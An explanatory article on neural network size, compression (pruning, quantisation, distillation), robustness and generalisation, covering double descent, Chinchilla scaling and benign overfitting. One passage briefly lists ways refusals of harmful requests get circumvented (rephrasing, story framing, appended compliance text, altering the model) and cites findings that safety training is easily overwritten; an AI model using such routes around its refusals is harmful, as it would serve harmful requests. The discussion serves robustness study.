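# Neural network size, robustness and generalisation, and what they imply for deploying compressed models

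## What do size, compression, robustness and generalisation mean?

A neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values, called parameters or weights. The input, such as a photograph or a passage of text, enters as a list of numbers and passes through a series of layers. Each layer multiplies the incoming numbers by its weights, adds up the products, applies a simple non-linear function and passes the result on. The last layer produces the output, which is a probability for each possible label in an image classifier, or for each possible next word or word fragment in a language model. Size, unless qualified, means the number of parameters.

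Large networks often predict better than small ones, but they need more memory and computation. Compression shrinks a network, usually after training, so that it can run on a phone, a laptop or a cheaper server. The compressed network may keep more of one advantage than another, because compression can affect accuracy on ordinary inputs and resistance to unusual ones differently.

### Training and generalisation

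Training starts from random weights and a set of examples with known answers. A loss function measures how far the network's outputs are from those answers. For every weight, the training program works out whether a small increase would raise or lower the loss, then shifts all the weights slightly in the direction that lowers it. Repeating this many thousands of times reduces the error on the training examples, sometimes to zero.

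Generalisation is good performance on data that played no part in training. Low error on the training examples is weak evidence of it, since a network could memorise the answers. A spam filter that has memorised old messages, for example, may still fail to sort new ones. Researchers therefore hold back a test set during training and measure the error on it. The generalisation gap is the difference between the test error and the training error. A network that gets 2% of its training examples and 9% of its test examples wrong has a gap of 7 percentage points.

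The interpolation threshold is the smallest number of parameters a network needs to fit every training example. A network with more parameters than that is overparameterised.

### Four meanings of robustness

A test set normally comes from the same source as the training data, so it cannot reveal that a network relies on some peculiarity of that source. *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision* (Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues, 2019) describes an earlier experiment with handwritten digits in which the position of a single pixel indicated the right answer. A network can score well on such images by using that pixel, but it will do badly when the pixel is removed. Photographs contain subtler cues. Yin and colleagues filtered the pictures in ImageNet, a standard collection with 1,000 categories, to leave only fine detail that is almost invisible to people. Networks trained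 on the filtered pictures still classified about half of them correctly.

Robustness is the general word for how well performance holds up when inputs change. It covers at least four different properties.

Accuracy on corrupted inputs is the easiest form of robustness to measure. *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) introduced ImageNet-C, a test that applies 15 kinds of corruption, including noise, blur, fog and JPEG compression, to ImageNet pictures at five levels of severity. The score is an average over all the kinds and levels.

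Accuracy under distribution shift is accuracy on data that differ from the training data but have not been tampered with. ObjectNet, for example, shows familiar objects from odd angles and against unexpected backgrounds. *Lost in Vagueness* (2025), a study of robustness rules in the EU's AI Act, notes that the literature commonly has just two categories, adversarial and "natural" robustness, with corruption and shift both in the second. Corruption and shift are worth separating because robustness to one may not bring robustness to the other. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori, Dave and colleagues, 2020) evaluated 204 ImageNet models under 213 conditions and found that robustness to artificial damage often carried over little or not at all to naturally occurring shifts. Training on larger and more varied data helped most with natural shifts,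 but even that did not always work. The two kinds of robustness are still related to some extent, since *Using Synthetic Corruptions to Measure Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts* (2021) found that some selections of corruptions predict natural robustness much better than others.

What counts as a shift also depends on the training data. Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) point out in *LAION-C* that image collections scraped from the web contain plenty of blurred and over-compressed pictures. A model trained on such a collection may do well on ImageNet-C because the damage is familiar, and its score would then be weak evidence of how it would handle new kinds of damage.

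Resistance to adversarial examples is a worst-case property. An adversarial example is an input deliberately altered to make the model get it wrong, often too slightly for a person to notice. Hendrycks and Dietterich's corruption score averages over damage that takes no account of the model, whereas in an adversarial test an attacker searches for the most harmful change within a fixed limit, such as a maximum change to each pixel. The attack success rate is the share of the model's previously correct answers that the attack makes wrong. The usual defence is adversarial training, which adds adversarial examples with their correct answers to the training data. A related quantity is the Lipschitz constant, the largest ratio of change in a function's output to change in its input. If the constant is 3, changing the input by 0.1 can change the output by at most 0.3. A function with a low constant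 is smooth, meaning that small changes to its input cannot change its output much.

A claim that one network is "more robust" than another means little without the budget, which is the size of the permitted change. *A Comprehensive Study on Robustness of Image Classification Models* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2023) describes two earlier studies that disagreed about whether transformers, a newer type of network, resist attack better than convolutional ones, and traces the disagreement to the studies' different budgets.

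For language models, a fourth property is the refusal rate, the share of harmful requests that a model declines. Developers train models to decline such requests, and these refusals are robust if the model still declines when a user rephrases the request, places it in a story or appends text designed to make the model comply, or when somebody alters the model itself.

### Why a model can have one without another

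A training method that protects a network against one kind of change can make it more vulnerable to another. Yin and colleagues cite an earlier result on small images in which adversarial training helped against noise but cut accuracy under the most severe contrast change from 85.66% to 55.29%. They attribute this to the network relying less on fine detail and more on broad patches of light and dark. Noise mostly disturbs fine detail, while fog and contrast changes alter the broad patches. This explanation is incomplete, because training on artificial noise with the same frequency profile as fog reduced accuracy on real fog images.

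Liu and colleagues report a similar trade-off for natural shifts. Their adversarially trained version of ResNet50, a common image classifier, scored 66.1% on ordinary ImageNet pictures, against 75.9% for the normally trained version, and 9.1% against 17.9% on ObjectNet. It did better on artistic renderings of objects, at 40.3% against 35.4%, so the effect of adversarial training can depend on the type of distribution shift. It is also common for a model to cope well with shifted data but poorly with adversarial attacks. *Extending ZACH-ViT to Robust Medical Imaging* (2026) reports a medical image classifier that kept 0.92 of its normal performance under common corruptions but only 0.18 under a strong adversarial attack.

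For language models, the gap between ability and refusal is probably related to how much training each receives. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) summarises an argument by Wei and colleagues that general abilities come from vast amounts of data, while safety training uses relatively little and fits the particular patterns in it. Refusals are also unusually uniform. *When Safety Becomes An Outlier* (2026) found that the most frequent opening made up over 20% of responses to harmful instructions, compared with about 1% for ordinary instructions. It argues that such special-case behaviour is easy to learn and easy to overwrite in later training. We would need separate evidence to know whether rounding the weights has a similar effect to further training.

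There is a trap in the measurement as well. Taori and colleagues imagine one model whose accuracy falls from 80% to 75% under a shift and another that falls from 90% to 76%. The second is more accurate on both tests, yet it loses 14 points where the first loses 5, and on their usage the first is the more robust. (Anyone who had to pick one of the two would still, on these figures, pick the second.) To separate the two ideas they fit a trend β that predicts a standard model's accuracy under shift from its accuracy on the ordinary test. They then define effective robustness as the amount by which a model beats that prediction:

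ρ(f) = acc₂(f) − β(acc₁(f))

Here acc₁ is accuracy on the ordinary test and acc₂ is accuracy on the shifted one. The distinction matters when comparing models of different sizes. *CNS-Bench* (2025), which tests classifiers on images with gradually increasing changes such as snow, found that larger models were more robust and attributed part of this to their higher accuracy on ordinary images.

### Four ways to compress a network

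Pruning sets weights to zero or removes whole units, usually those that rank lowest on some measure of importance. The simplest measure is a weight's absolute value. Zeroing single weights leaves the network's tables of numbers the same shape, so an ordinary chip still multiplies by the zeros and saves no time. Removing entire neurons or layers produces a smaller network that any chip runs faster, but it removes useful weights along with useless ones. *Network Edge Inference for Large Language Models* (2026) lists the main drawbacks as the need for special hardware when zeroing single weights and the loss of accuracy when removing whole units.

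Low-rank approximation replaces a large table of weights, called a matrix, with the product of two thin ones. A matrix of 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns holds about 16.8 million weights. Two matrices of 4,096 × 512 and 512 × 4,096 together hold about 4.2 million, a quarter as many. A common way to find them is singular value decomposition, which splits the matrix into components and ranks them by singular value, a measure of how much each contributes. *Frugal Machine Learning for Energy-efficient, and Resource-aware Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes keeping the components with the largest singular values and dropping the rest. The method works well only if the dropped components contribute little.

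Distillation trains a small network, the student, to imitate the outputs of a large one, the teacher. The teacher's output for a picture might be 90% cat, 9% lynx and 1% truck, which holds more information than the label "cat". *Model compression using knowledge distillation with integrated gradients* (2025) calls such outputs "soft outputs". Unlike the other methods, distillation produces new weights, so it needs a full round of training, and the student may be too small for the teacher's harder tasks.

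Quantisation stores each weight with fewer bits, for example 4 instead of 16. Full precision means the number format in which the developer trained and released the model, now usually 16 bits per weight. Developers can combine compression methods, for example by pruning a network and then quantising the remaining weights. *Compression Trinity* (2026) describes such combinations as a promising way to achieve high compression.

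### Rounding five weights to four bits

Four bits can represent 16 values. *SVDQuant* (2024) describes a common scheme that uses the whole numbers from −7 to 7 and a shared step size s, equal to the largest absolute weight divided by 7. Each weight w is stored as the whole number nearest to w/s, and multiplying that number by s gives an approximation of w.

In the set of weights 0.70, −0.32, 0.18, −0.07 and 0.44, the largest is 0.70, so the step is 0.10. The weight −0.32 becomes −3, which stands for −0.30, an error of 0.02. If the largest weight were 2.80 instead of 0.70, the step would be 0.40, and the other four weights would be rounded to a grid four times as coarse.

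| Original weight | Rounded, step 0.10 | Error | Rounded, step 0.40 | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 (first case) or 2.80 (second) | 0.70 | 0 | 2.80 | 0 |
| −0.32 | −0.30 | 0.02 | −0.40 | 0.08 |
| 0.18 | 0.20 | 0.02 | 0.00 | 0.18 |
| −0.07 | −0.10 | 0.03 | 0.00 | 0.07 |
| 0.44 | 0.40 | 0.04 | 0.40 | 0.04 |

The average error on the four unchanged weights rises from about 0.03 to about 0.09, and two of them round to zero. If the first weight were 7.00, the step would be 1.00 and all four would round to zero. Outliers on this scale do occur. *The case for 4-bit precision* (2022) reports that, in language models, the weights of units that produce outlying values can have up to 20 times the spread of those in other units.

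The problem is much milder at 8 bits. The scheme then runs from −127 to 127, so even with the 2.80 outlier the step is only about 0.022. The damage also does not grow in proportion to the bits removed. *When Flat Minima Fail* (2026) followed a model through 143,000 training steps and found that the performance gap from 8-bit rounding never reached 1%, while the gap from 4-bit rounding climbed to 517%. This case is extreme, but it shows why a good result at 8 bits is not evidence that the model will perform well at 4 bits.

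Engineers limit the damage from outliers in several ways. The simplest is to give each small group of weights its own step size, so that one large weight makes rounding coarser only within its group. According to *Grid Games* (2026), a group is typically 16 or 32 values in the 4-bit formats that recent chips support. *ICQuant* (2025) found that the largest 5% of weights took up about half of the total range, and rounds them separately from the rest. *StagQ* (2026) stores some extreme weights separately. On one model at two bits, removing them before setting the rounding grid eliminated 26.9% of the error, but removing them afterwards eliminated only 6.2%, because they had already stretched the grid for the other weights.

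### Formats and memory

Post-training quantisation rounds the weights of a trained network without training it further. Quantisation-aware training simulates the rounding during training, so that the network learns weights that tolerate it. Agnihotri, Xu and Vath (2026), in *Jagged Robustness*, say the post-training approach is popular because it takes little computation. Kadadekar (2026), in *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization*, describes it as part of the default method for running language models locally or on a tight budget.

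The names GGUF, AWQ and GPTQ recur in the downloads. GGUF is a file format for running language models on ordinary computers, and it usually holds weights rounded in small blocks, which the software expands again for the computation, as Qwen's *llama.cpp* documentation explains. AWQ, short for activation-aware weight quantisation, runs sample text through the network to find the weights that most affect its outputs, then rescales them so that rounding introduces less error. GPTQ also uses sample text. It rounds the weights in sequence and adjusts those not yet rounded to cancel part of the error so far.

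Storing each parameter in fewer bits reduces the memory a model needs. Seventy billion parameters take 140 GB at 16 bits (two bytes) each and 35 GB at 4 bits (half a byte). Harvard Edge's *How Much Memory Does Llama-3 70B Actually Need?* (2026) gives the same figures and notes that an H100, a data-centre chip with 80 GB of memory, can hold the 4-bit version but not the 16-bit one.

Real files are somewhat larger. llama.cpp's *quantize* documentation lists 43.1 GB for a 70-billion-parameter model in Q4_K_M, a popular "4-bit" GGUF type, and 4.89 bits per weight for the 8-billion version. The extra bits store each block's step sizes and keep some parts of the network at higher precision. A fair comparison by memory should therefore use actual file sizes.

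### Three comparisons

Much confusion about size and compression comes from mixing up three comparisons. A size comparison is between a large network and a small one, each trained from scratch. A before-and-after comparison is between a network and its own compressed version. An equal-memory comparison is between a compressed large network and a small one that uses the same memory, such as 70 billion parameters at 4 bits and 17.5 billion at 16 bits.

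Agnihotri and colleagues' scores for two Qwen3 models, with 4 billion and 1.7 billion parameters, show how the answers can differ. TruthfulQA tests whether a model avoids common falsehoods, and ETHICS tests moral judgement. The memory figures come from simple multiplication.

| Model | Memory for weights | TruthfulQA | ETHICS |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 billion, 16 bits | 8 GB | 51.47% | 68.22% |
| 4 billion, 4 bits | 2 GB | 51.86% | 62.87% |
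| 1.7 billion, 16 bits | 3.4 GB | 45.89% | 64.38% |
| 1.7 billion, 8 bits | 1.7 GB | 46.80% | 65.38% |

At 16 bits, the larger model scores higher on both tests. Compressing it to 4 bits does not lower its TruthfulQA score but lowers its ETHICS score by more than 5 points. In about 2 GB of memory, the compressed larger model scores 5 points higher than the smaller model on TruthfulQA and 2.5 points lower on ETHICS. Nobody could have predicted this split knowing only that the larger model was better. Knowing only how much it lost in compression would not be enough either, since the result also depends on how good the smaller model is.

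The figures illustrate the logic but cannot be used to rank the models, because the test conditions differed and chance alone can shift a score on 300 questions by several points. The larger model answered 300 questions per test with no worked examples in the prompt, while the smaller one answered up to 1,000 with five examples.

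## Do larger networks generalise better?

When two networks learn from the same data by the same method, the larger one usually makes fewer errors on new data. Statisticians long expected the opposite beyond a certain size. *On the Implicit Bias in Deep-Learning Algorithms* (Vardi, 2022) illustrates why with points scattered around a polynomial of degree 3. A degree-8 polynomial has more coefficients, so it can bend to pass closer to the points, but it predicts new points worse because it follows the scatter. Textbooks therefore drew test error as a U-shaped curve against model size. Error falls while extra parameters help a model capture real structure, then rises once they let it fit random noise in the sample. On this view, the best size is at the bottom of the U, and a model with zero training error is too large.

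### A second descent

Belkin, Hsu and colleagues (2018), in *Reconciling modern machine learning practice and the bias-variance trade-off*, measured test error beyond the interpolation threshold. Their simplest network had a fixed, random first layer, so training adjusted only the second. They trained it at increasing widths on 10,000 handwritten digits from MNIST, a standard collection. As width increased, test error fell, rose to a peak at 10,000 units, where the network could just fit every training digit, and then fell again. At the peak, the network could not classify new digits at all. Much wider networks had lower test error than the best network in the U-shaped part of the curve.

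An ordinary network with one hidden layer behaved similarly on 4,000 digits. Each digit has ten possible answers, so the network had 40,000 numbers to match. As expected, the threshold appeared at about 40,000 parameters, which corresponds to only about 50 hidden units.

In *Deep Double Descent* (2019), Nakkiran, Kaplun and colleagues looked for the same pattern in more modern networks. They varied the width of the layers in ResNet18, an image classifier, up to the standard 64 channels. They trained each version for 4,000 passes through CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten categories, with up to 20% of the labels replaced by random wrong ones. With wrong labels in the data, test error peaked where the networks could only just fit the training set. Changes that made the training set harder to fit, such as more wrong labels, more examples or randomly cropped and flipped copies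 of the pictures, moved the peak towards larger networks.

Because of this shift, more training data can make a network perform worse. A network that comfortably fits a small training set may only just fit a larger one, which puts it at the peak. In one translation experiment, some networks did worse with 18,000 training sentences than with 4,000.

Without wrong labels, the peak in test error on CIFAR-10 flattened into a plateau, but the peak remained on CIFAR-100, which has 100 categories, and on translation. It mostly disappeared when training stopped at the best point, as it usually does in practice, instead of running to the end.

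*Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (2025) traces the pattern about three decades further back, to work by Manfred Opper, and reproduces it in a linear model. The next section covers why extra parameters might help.

Later work has confirmed the second descent much more often than the peak. *Rethinking Bias-Variance Trade-off for Generalization of Neural Networks* (2020) found that error most often fell with size without a peak, and that double descent appeared after adding wrong labels. *Class-wise Activation Unravelling the Engima of Deep Double Descent* (2024) also concludes that a peak at the threshold does not always occur. In *Penalizing Localized Dirichlet Energies in Low Rank Tensor Products* (2026), networks with 2 to 10,000 hidden units learned MNIST digits. Ten units were enough to fit the training data, and test error kept falling from there up to 10,000 units.

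*Implicit Regularization and Generalization in Overparameterized Neural Networks* (Johannsen, 2026) reports a small rerun on 10,000 MNIST digits in which larger networks generalised better, but the gain soon levelled off. Test accuracy was 95.4% for the smallest network that fitted every training example (about 28,000 parameters) and 96.7% at 135,000 parameters, but only 96.8% at 2.9 million. The paper also reports a peak on CIFAR-10, but the network at that peak got only 45.8% of its training examples right, so it was far from the interpolation threshold. Its test accuracy also varied by 17.5 points between runs, so a few failed training runs are a likelier explanation for the peak.

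Developers are unlikely to hit the peak by accident. Jeffares and van der Schaar (2025), in *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable*, note that it generally does not appear in studies of language models or vision transformers at increasing sizes. They suggest that the usual safeguards against overfitting, such as stopping training early, may prevent it. Some networks are also too small to reach it. Belkin and colleagues estimate that fitting all of ImageNet, which has about a million pictures in a thousand categories, may take a billion parameters, more than many ImageNet classifiers had.

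Image generators are an exception. A diffusion model learns to remove noise from training pictures, then generates new ones by starting from pure noise. Urfin, Bonnaire and colleagues (2026), in *Double Descent and Malign Overfitting in Diffusion Models*, trained diffusion models with 29,000 to 240 million parameters on between 512 and 8,192 small photographs of faces. As the networks grew, test error rose, peaked and fell again, but it settled above its earlier minimum because the largest networks were memorising the faces. Error began to rise when the number of parameters roughly equalled the number of pictures, long before the peak. The largest networks still did best when training stopped early, so the problem was training large networks for too long on too few pictures.

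### What a doubling is worth in a language model

Language models give the clearest measurements of the gain from size, because researchers have trained whole families of them for the purpose. The usual measure is the loss on new text. It is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token (word or word fragment) that actually came next, averaged over the text. In 2022 Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind trained more than 400 models of different sizes on different amounts of text and fitted a formula to the results. It is known as the Chinchilla scaling law, after a model they designed with its help:

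R(N,D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

R is the predicted loss, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. E is the irreducible error, which *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better with Scale* (Finzi, Kapoor and colleagues, 2025) describes as the truly random part of natural text, which no model can predict. A/N^α is the extra loss from having a limited number of parameters, and B/D^β is the extra loss from limited data. The constants A and B set the size of these two losses, and the exponents α and β set how fast they shrink as N and D grow.

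Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, tried to replicate the fit with 240 data points that they reconstructed from a published chart. Their constants (E = 1.8172, A = 482.01, α = 0.3478, B = 2085.43 and β = 0.3658) differed from the original ones, and it later turned out that the original fitting program had stopped too early. With the new constants, the formula gives the following losses.

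| Parameters | Training tokens | Loss from limited size | Loss from limited data | Total, including E |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 20 billion | 0.357 | 0.356 | 2.530 |
| 2 billion | 20 billion | 0.281 | 0.356 | 2.454 |
| 8 billion | 20 billion | 0.173 | 0.356 | 2.346 |
| Unlimited | 20 billion | 0 | 0.356 | 2.173 |
| 2.8 billion | 57 billion | 0.249 | 0.243 | 2.309 |

Doubling the parameters from 1 to 2 billion lowers the loss by about 0.077, which raises the typical probability of the right token by about 8%. The next two doublings lower the loss by 0.060 and 0.047, because each doubling removes about a fifth of the remaining loss from limited size. With 20 billion training tokens, adding parameters cannot bring the loss below 2.173. By 8 billion parameters, limited data adds twice as much loss as limited size, and adding text would help more than adding parameters.

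Computation is usually limited too. Training a network with N parameters on D tokens takes roughly 6 × N × D arithmetic operations, so the network with 2.8 billion parameters and 57 billion tokens takes about as much computation to train as the one with 8 billion parameters and 20 billion tokens. The smaller network has the lower loss. A larger network can therefore be better when the amount of data is fixed but worse when the amount of computation is fixed.

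The standard method for fitting the constants, which *Ambiguous Fits* (2026) sets out, starts a search from each of 4,500 points on a grid of possible values and keeps the best result. Estimates of β vary noticeably between versions of the fit. Hoffmann and colleagues put it at 0.285, Besiroglu and colleagues at 0.366, and *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2* (2026) at between 0.44 and 0.46. These differences matter little for the example, because all three sets of constants give a gain of between 0.075 and 0.077 from doubling 1 billion parameters, and a limit of about 2.17 for 20 billion tokens. However, the share of that limit due to the randomness of text rather than the shortage of data varies between the sets, which affects predictions for much larger training runs.

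The best-known practical result, that about 20 training tokens per parameter works best for a fixed training budget, has held up well. Hoffmann and colleagues used that ratio for Chinchilla itself, although their original constants implied about 70. Besiroglu and colleagues' fit implies about 20. Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling*, found that the published parameter counts were ambiguous by up to 15.2% and that the ratio stayed near 20 whichever count they used.

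Larger language models do better on new text mainly because they fit the training text better, rather than because their generalisation gap is smaller. Finzi and colleagues divide test loss into the irreducible error, the shortfall in fitting the training text and the generalisation gap. They note that the gap tends to be extremely small for language models that see their text about once. They also prove an upper limit on the gap that tightens as models and data grow together. In their worked illustration, the limit is about 1.8 when the training loss is about 2, which is much too loose to show how large the gap is.

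### Accuracy on shifted data

For image classifiers, accuracy under natural distribution shift largely follows accuracy on the original test set. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, built a new ImageNet test set using the original procedure. Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 percentage points, but the ranking of the models barely changed, and each additional point on the old test set corresponded to slightly more than a point on the new one. Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, found similarly close relationships for satellite images and wildlife photographs, across different architectures, training-set sizes and training durations. The relationship was weaker for some artificial corruptions and for tissue slides from different hospitals.

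Size therefore explains less of a network's robustness than it might seem to. Suppose that a larger network scores 80% on the ordinary test and a smaller one 70%, and that each extra point on the ordinary test normally comes with 1.1 extra points on the shifted one. We would expect the larger network to score 11 points higher on the shifted test. If it does exactly that, its effective robustness is no better than the smaller network's, and we have no reason to think that its size protects it against shift beyond what its higher ordinary score predicts.

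Networks that clearly beat the trend have usually been trained on different data. The best-known case is CLIP, which learned from pictures and captions gathered from the web. *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training* (Fang, Ilharco and colleagues, 2022) tested five possible causes of CLIP's advantage, including the amount of data and the use of language, and concluded that the main one was the variety of the training pictures.

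### When a shortcut works for most examples

Averages can also hide a group of inputs on which the larger network does worse. Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020) studied this in *An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations*. A spurious correlation is a link between the right answer and an irrelevant cue that holds in most training examples. In CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, the task was to tell whether a person had blond hair. Only 1,387 of the 162,770 training pictures showed blond men, so a network could do well by treating men as dark-haired. In a second collection, Waterbirds, the cue was the background, and only 56 of the 4,795 training pictures showed a waterbird on land.

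Sagawa and colleagues varied the size of the networks and gave the rare groups extra weight in training, the standard remedy. As the networks grew past the interpolation threshold, average error fell while error on the worst-off group rose. In a companion study by Sagawa, Koh and colleagues (2020), *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, a large classifier trained in the ordinary way got 94.8% of CelebA test pictures right overall, but only 41.1% in its worst group.

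The proposed explanation is that a large network can use the shortcut for most examples and memorise the few exceptions. It then already gets the exceptions right, so giving them extra weight corrects nothing. A small network cannot memorise them, so the extra weight forces it to use the hair instead of the shortcut. Discarding pictures from the common groups until all groups were the same size made large networks do well on the rare groups again.

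I would not generalise from this to all large networks, and later evidence is a good reason for caution.

In *The Effect of Model Size on Worst-Group Generalization*, Pham, Chan and colleagues (2021) varied the size of several kinds of image and language network without giving rare groups extra weight. Larger networks did no worse on the worst-performing group and sometimes did better, most consistently when they had been pretrained on a large general dataset. The two results are probably compatible, because without the extra weight small networks also rely on the shortcut and so have no advantage over larger ones.

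### Tasks on which larger language models did worse

Larger models were generally less truthful on *TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021), a set of 817 questions that tests whether models repeat common falsehoods. GPT-J, with 6 billion parameters, was 17% less truthful than a related model with 125 million, presumably because it had learned popular misconceptions more thoroughly. The best model in the study answered 58% of the questions truthfully, compared with 94% for people.

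The Inverse Scaling Prize invited people to submit tasks on which larger models did worse. *Inverse Scaling* (McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2023) describes the 11 winners. One of them, hindsight neglect, asks whether a bet was worth taking. The worked examples in the prompt all describe good bets that won or bad bets that lost, while the test question describes a good bet that lost or a bad bet that won. Larger models were more likely to learn the wrong rule from the examples and judge the bet by its result.

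Many of these trends reversed at greater scale. In *Inverse Scaling Can Become U-Shaped* (2022), Jason Wei, Najoung Kim and colleagues tested models with up to 540 billion parameters and found that performance still fell steadily with size on only four of the 11 tasks. On six others, it fell and then recovered. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) shows that the trend also reversed with GPT-4 on the hindsight neglect task.

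On TruthfulQA, the training method seems to matter more than size. In the same OpenAI report, GPT-4 scored only slightly higher than its predecessor before training on human feedback, and much higher afterwards. The larger of the two Qwen3 models in the previous section also scored higher, contrary to the old pattern, although their test conditions differed. Inverse scaling is therefore a poor reason to prefer small models in general, but it shows that a lower average loss does not guarantee better performance on every task.

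### Why a new small model can beat an old large one

GPT-3, released in 2020, has 175 billion parameters and scored about 44% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects. According to Qwen's *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025), the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 base model scores about 73%. Other changes over those five years apparently more than made up for the model being about forty times smaller.

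One of those changes is the amount of training text. GPT-3 was trained on about 300 billion tokens, fewer than two per parameter. Qwen3 was trained on about 36 trillion, or 9,000 per parameter for the 4-billion-parameter model. By the 6 × N × D rule, the small model took nearly three times as much computation to train. Its tokens per parameter far exceed the Chinchilla ratio, but that ratio leaves out the computation needed to run the model afterwards. Finzi and colleagues note that many developers of open models account for both training and running, which favours smaller models trained for longer.

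More text cannot fully explain the improvement. With Besiroglu and colleagues' constants, the formula predicts a loss of at least 2.04 for a 4-billion-parameter model, even with unlimited data, and 2.01 for GPT-3, so GPT-3 should still be slightly ahead if the formula held for both models. But the constants describe one training recipe, which has since changed. Qwen's developers filtered their text more carefully and added material written by earlier models, much of it mathematics and code. Some of the improvement may also come from test questions, or close copies of them, appearing in the training text.

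The contribution of better algorithms is harder to estimate. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) retrained models with and without important inventions of the past decade and found that much of the gain in training efficiency appears only at large scale. They conclude that algorithms have improved much more slowly for small models than earlier estimates implied. Data and longer training are therefore the more likely reasons that small models have progressed.

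We can therefore learn very little about the effect of size by comparing GPT-3 with Qwen3. We need networks that differ as little as possible in anything but size, such as the Pythia family that Finzi and colleagues used, which runs from 70 million to 12 billion parameters and has public training data and intermediate versions. Within Qwen3, the larger model does better, as usual, with the 8-billion-parameter base model scoring about 77% on MMLU, 4 points more than the 4-billion-parameter one.

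## Why would extra parameters improve generalisation?

Extra parameters could help a network fit its training data more closely, or they could make training more likely to find a solution that generalises well when many solutions fit the data equally closely. An image classifier that already labels every training picture correctly can benefit only from the second effect. A language model trained on its text only once never fits that text perfectly, and it benefits mostly from the closer fit. Most explanations cover only one of these effects, which accounts for some of the disagreement between them.

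*Benign Interpolation and Occam's Razor* (Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn, 2026) traces the puzzle to an experiment in which Zhang and colleagues gave random labels to the training pictures in a standard collection. Common image networks still fitted the labels almost perfectly, although the labels had no relation to the pictures. When trained on the true labels, the same networks also fitted the training set, and they did well on new pictures. Classical learning theory limits the generalisation gap by a network's capacity, which is its ability to fit arbitrary labels. A network that can fit random labels has so much capacity that the limit is useless. Zhang and colleagues also switched off the usual safeguards against overfitting, such as penalties on large weights, and the networks lost only a little accuracy. Most functions that fit the training pictures do badly on new ones, so something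 else must favour the few that do well.

### Spreading noise over many directions

A perfect fit to noisy labels can be harmless, as a linear model with more unknowns than equations shows. Suppose the true rule is y = 3x and there are two training examples, each with a measurement error of +0.5. At x = 1 the label is 3.5 instead of 3, and at x = −1 it is −2.5 instead of −3. Each input also has D junk features, which are unrelated to y and equal either +a or −a. In the first example they are all +a. In the second, half are +a and half are −a. The model has one weight for x and one for each junk feature. With D + 1 unknowns and only two equations, infinitely many sets of weights fit both labels exactly.

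If gradient descent starts from zero, it reaches one particular set of weights. Each step adds multiples of the training inputs to the weights, so the weights move only in directions that the training inputs cover. The result is the minimum-norm solution, which has the smallest sum of squared weights. Here it gives x a weight of 6/(2 + Da²) and uses the junk weights to fit the remaining errors. The table shows what happens as the number of junk features grows and each one gets weaker, with Da² held at 0.01.

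| Unknowns | Size of each junk feature | Weight on x | Largest junk weight | Typical error that junk adds on a new input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.071 | 2.985 | 7.1 | 0.50 |
| 201 | 0.0071 | 2.985 | 0.71 | 0.05 |
| 20,001 | 0.00071 | 2.985 | 0.071 | 0.005 |

All three models fit both wrong labels exactly. With two junk features, the junk in a new input shifts the prediction by about 0.5. With 20,000, the model spreads the same noise over thousands of tiny weights, and their contributions almost cancel because the junk in a new input has random signs.

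This works only if the junk features are weak in total. With 20,000 junk features of the original size, 0.071, the weight on x falls to 0.06. The smallest solution then fits the labels almost entirely with junk features and misses the true rule.

*Benign Overfitting in Linear Regression* (Bartlett, Long and colleagues, 2019) gives general conditions for this effect, which it calls benign overfitting. The directions that are unimportant for prediction must far outnumber the training examples, when counted by effective rank. One version of effective rank is (Σλ)²/Σλ², where each λ is the variance of the data in one unimportant direction. A thousand directions with equal variance have an effective rank of 1,000, but if each variance is half the one before, the effective rank never exceeds 3, however many directions there are. *Uniform Convergence of Interpolators* (2021) extends the conditions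 to measures of size other than the sum of squares. In outline, the important directions must be few compared with the number of examples, and the unimportant ones must be numerous but weak in total.

Those requirements are demanding, and they concern the data as much as the model. *Benign Overfitting for General Norms and Distributions* (2026) finds that benign overfitting can behave very differently on data that do not follow the bell-shaped Gaussian distribution, even in well-studied cases. The linear account also shows only why a very large network need not suffer from fitting noise, not why it would beat the best small one. In the example, a model with no junk features would have given x a weight of exactly 3, so going from 3 unknowns to 20,001 only repaired the damage that the first two junk weights had done. A large network that beats the best small one must also be gaining something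 useful from its extra parameters.

### A preference for simple functions

Andrew Gordon Wilson's *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* offers a more general explanation, that a model flexible enough to fit anything can still generalise if it is biased towards simple solutions when several fit. His example is a polynomial of degree 150 with a penalty that doubles with each higher power of x. It can fit pure noise, but when the data follow a simple curve it mostly uses the low powers. A Gaussian process, a statistical model that can be equivalent to a network with infinitely many parameters, also reproduces the results of training on partly wrong labels. It fits every label, and its accuracy on new pictures declines gradually as the share of wrong labels grows.

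The argument rests on a theorem called the countable-hypothesis bound. With probability at least 1 − δ,

R(h) ≤ R̂(h) + Δ √[(ln 1/P(h) + ln 1/δ) / 2n]

Here h is the trained model, R(h) is its expected error on new data, and R̂(h) is its error on the n training examples. Δ is the range of the error on one example, which is 1 if an answer is either right or wrong. δ is the small chance that the guarantee fails. P(h) is a weight that we assign to each possible model before seeing the data, and the weights must sum to at most 1. A model with a larger P(h) gets a tighter guarantee, and the number of parameters does not appear in the formula.

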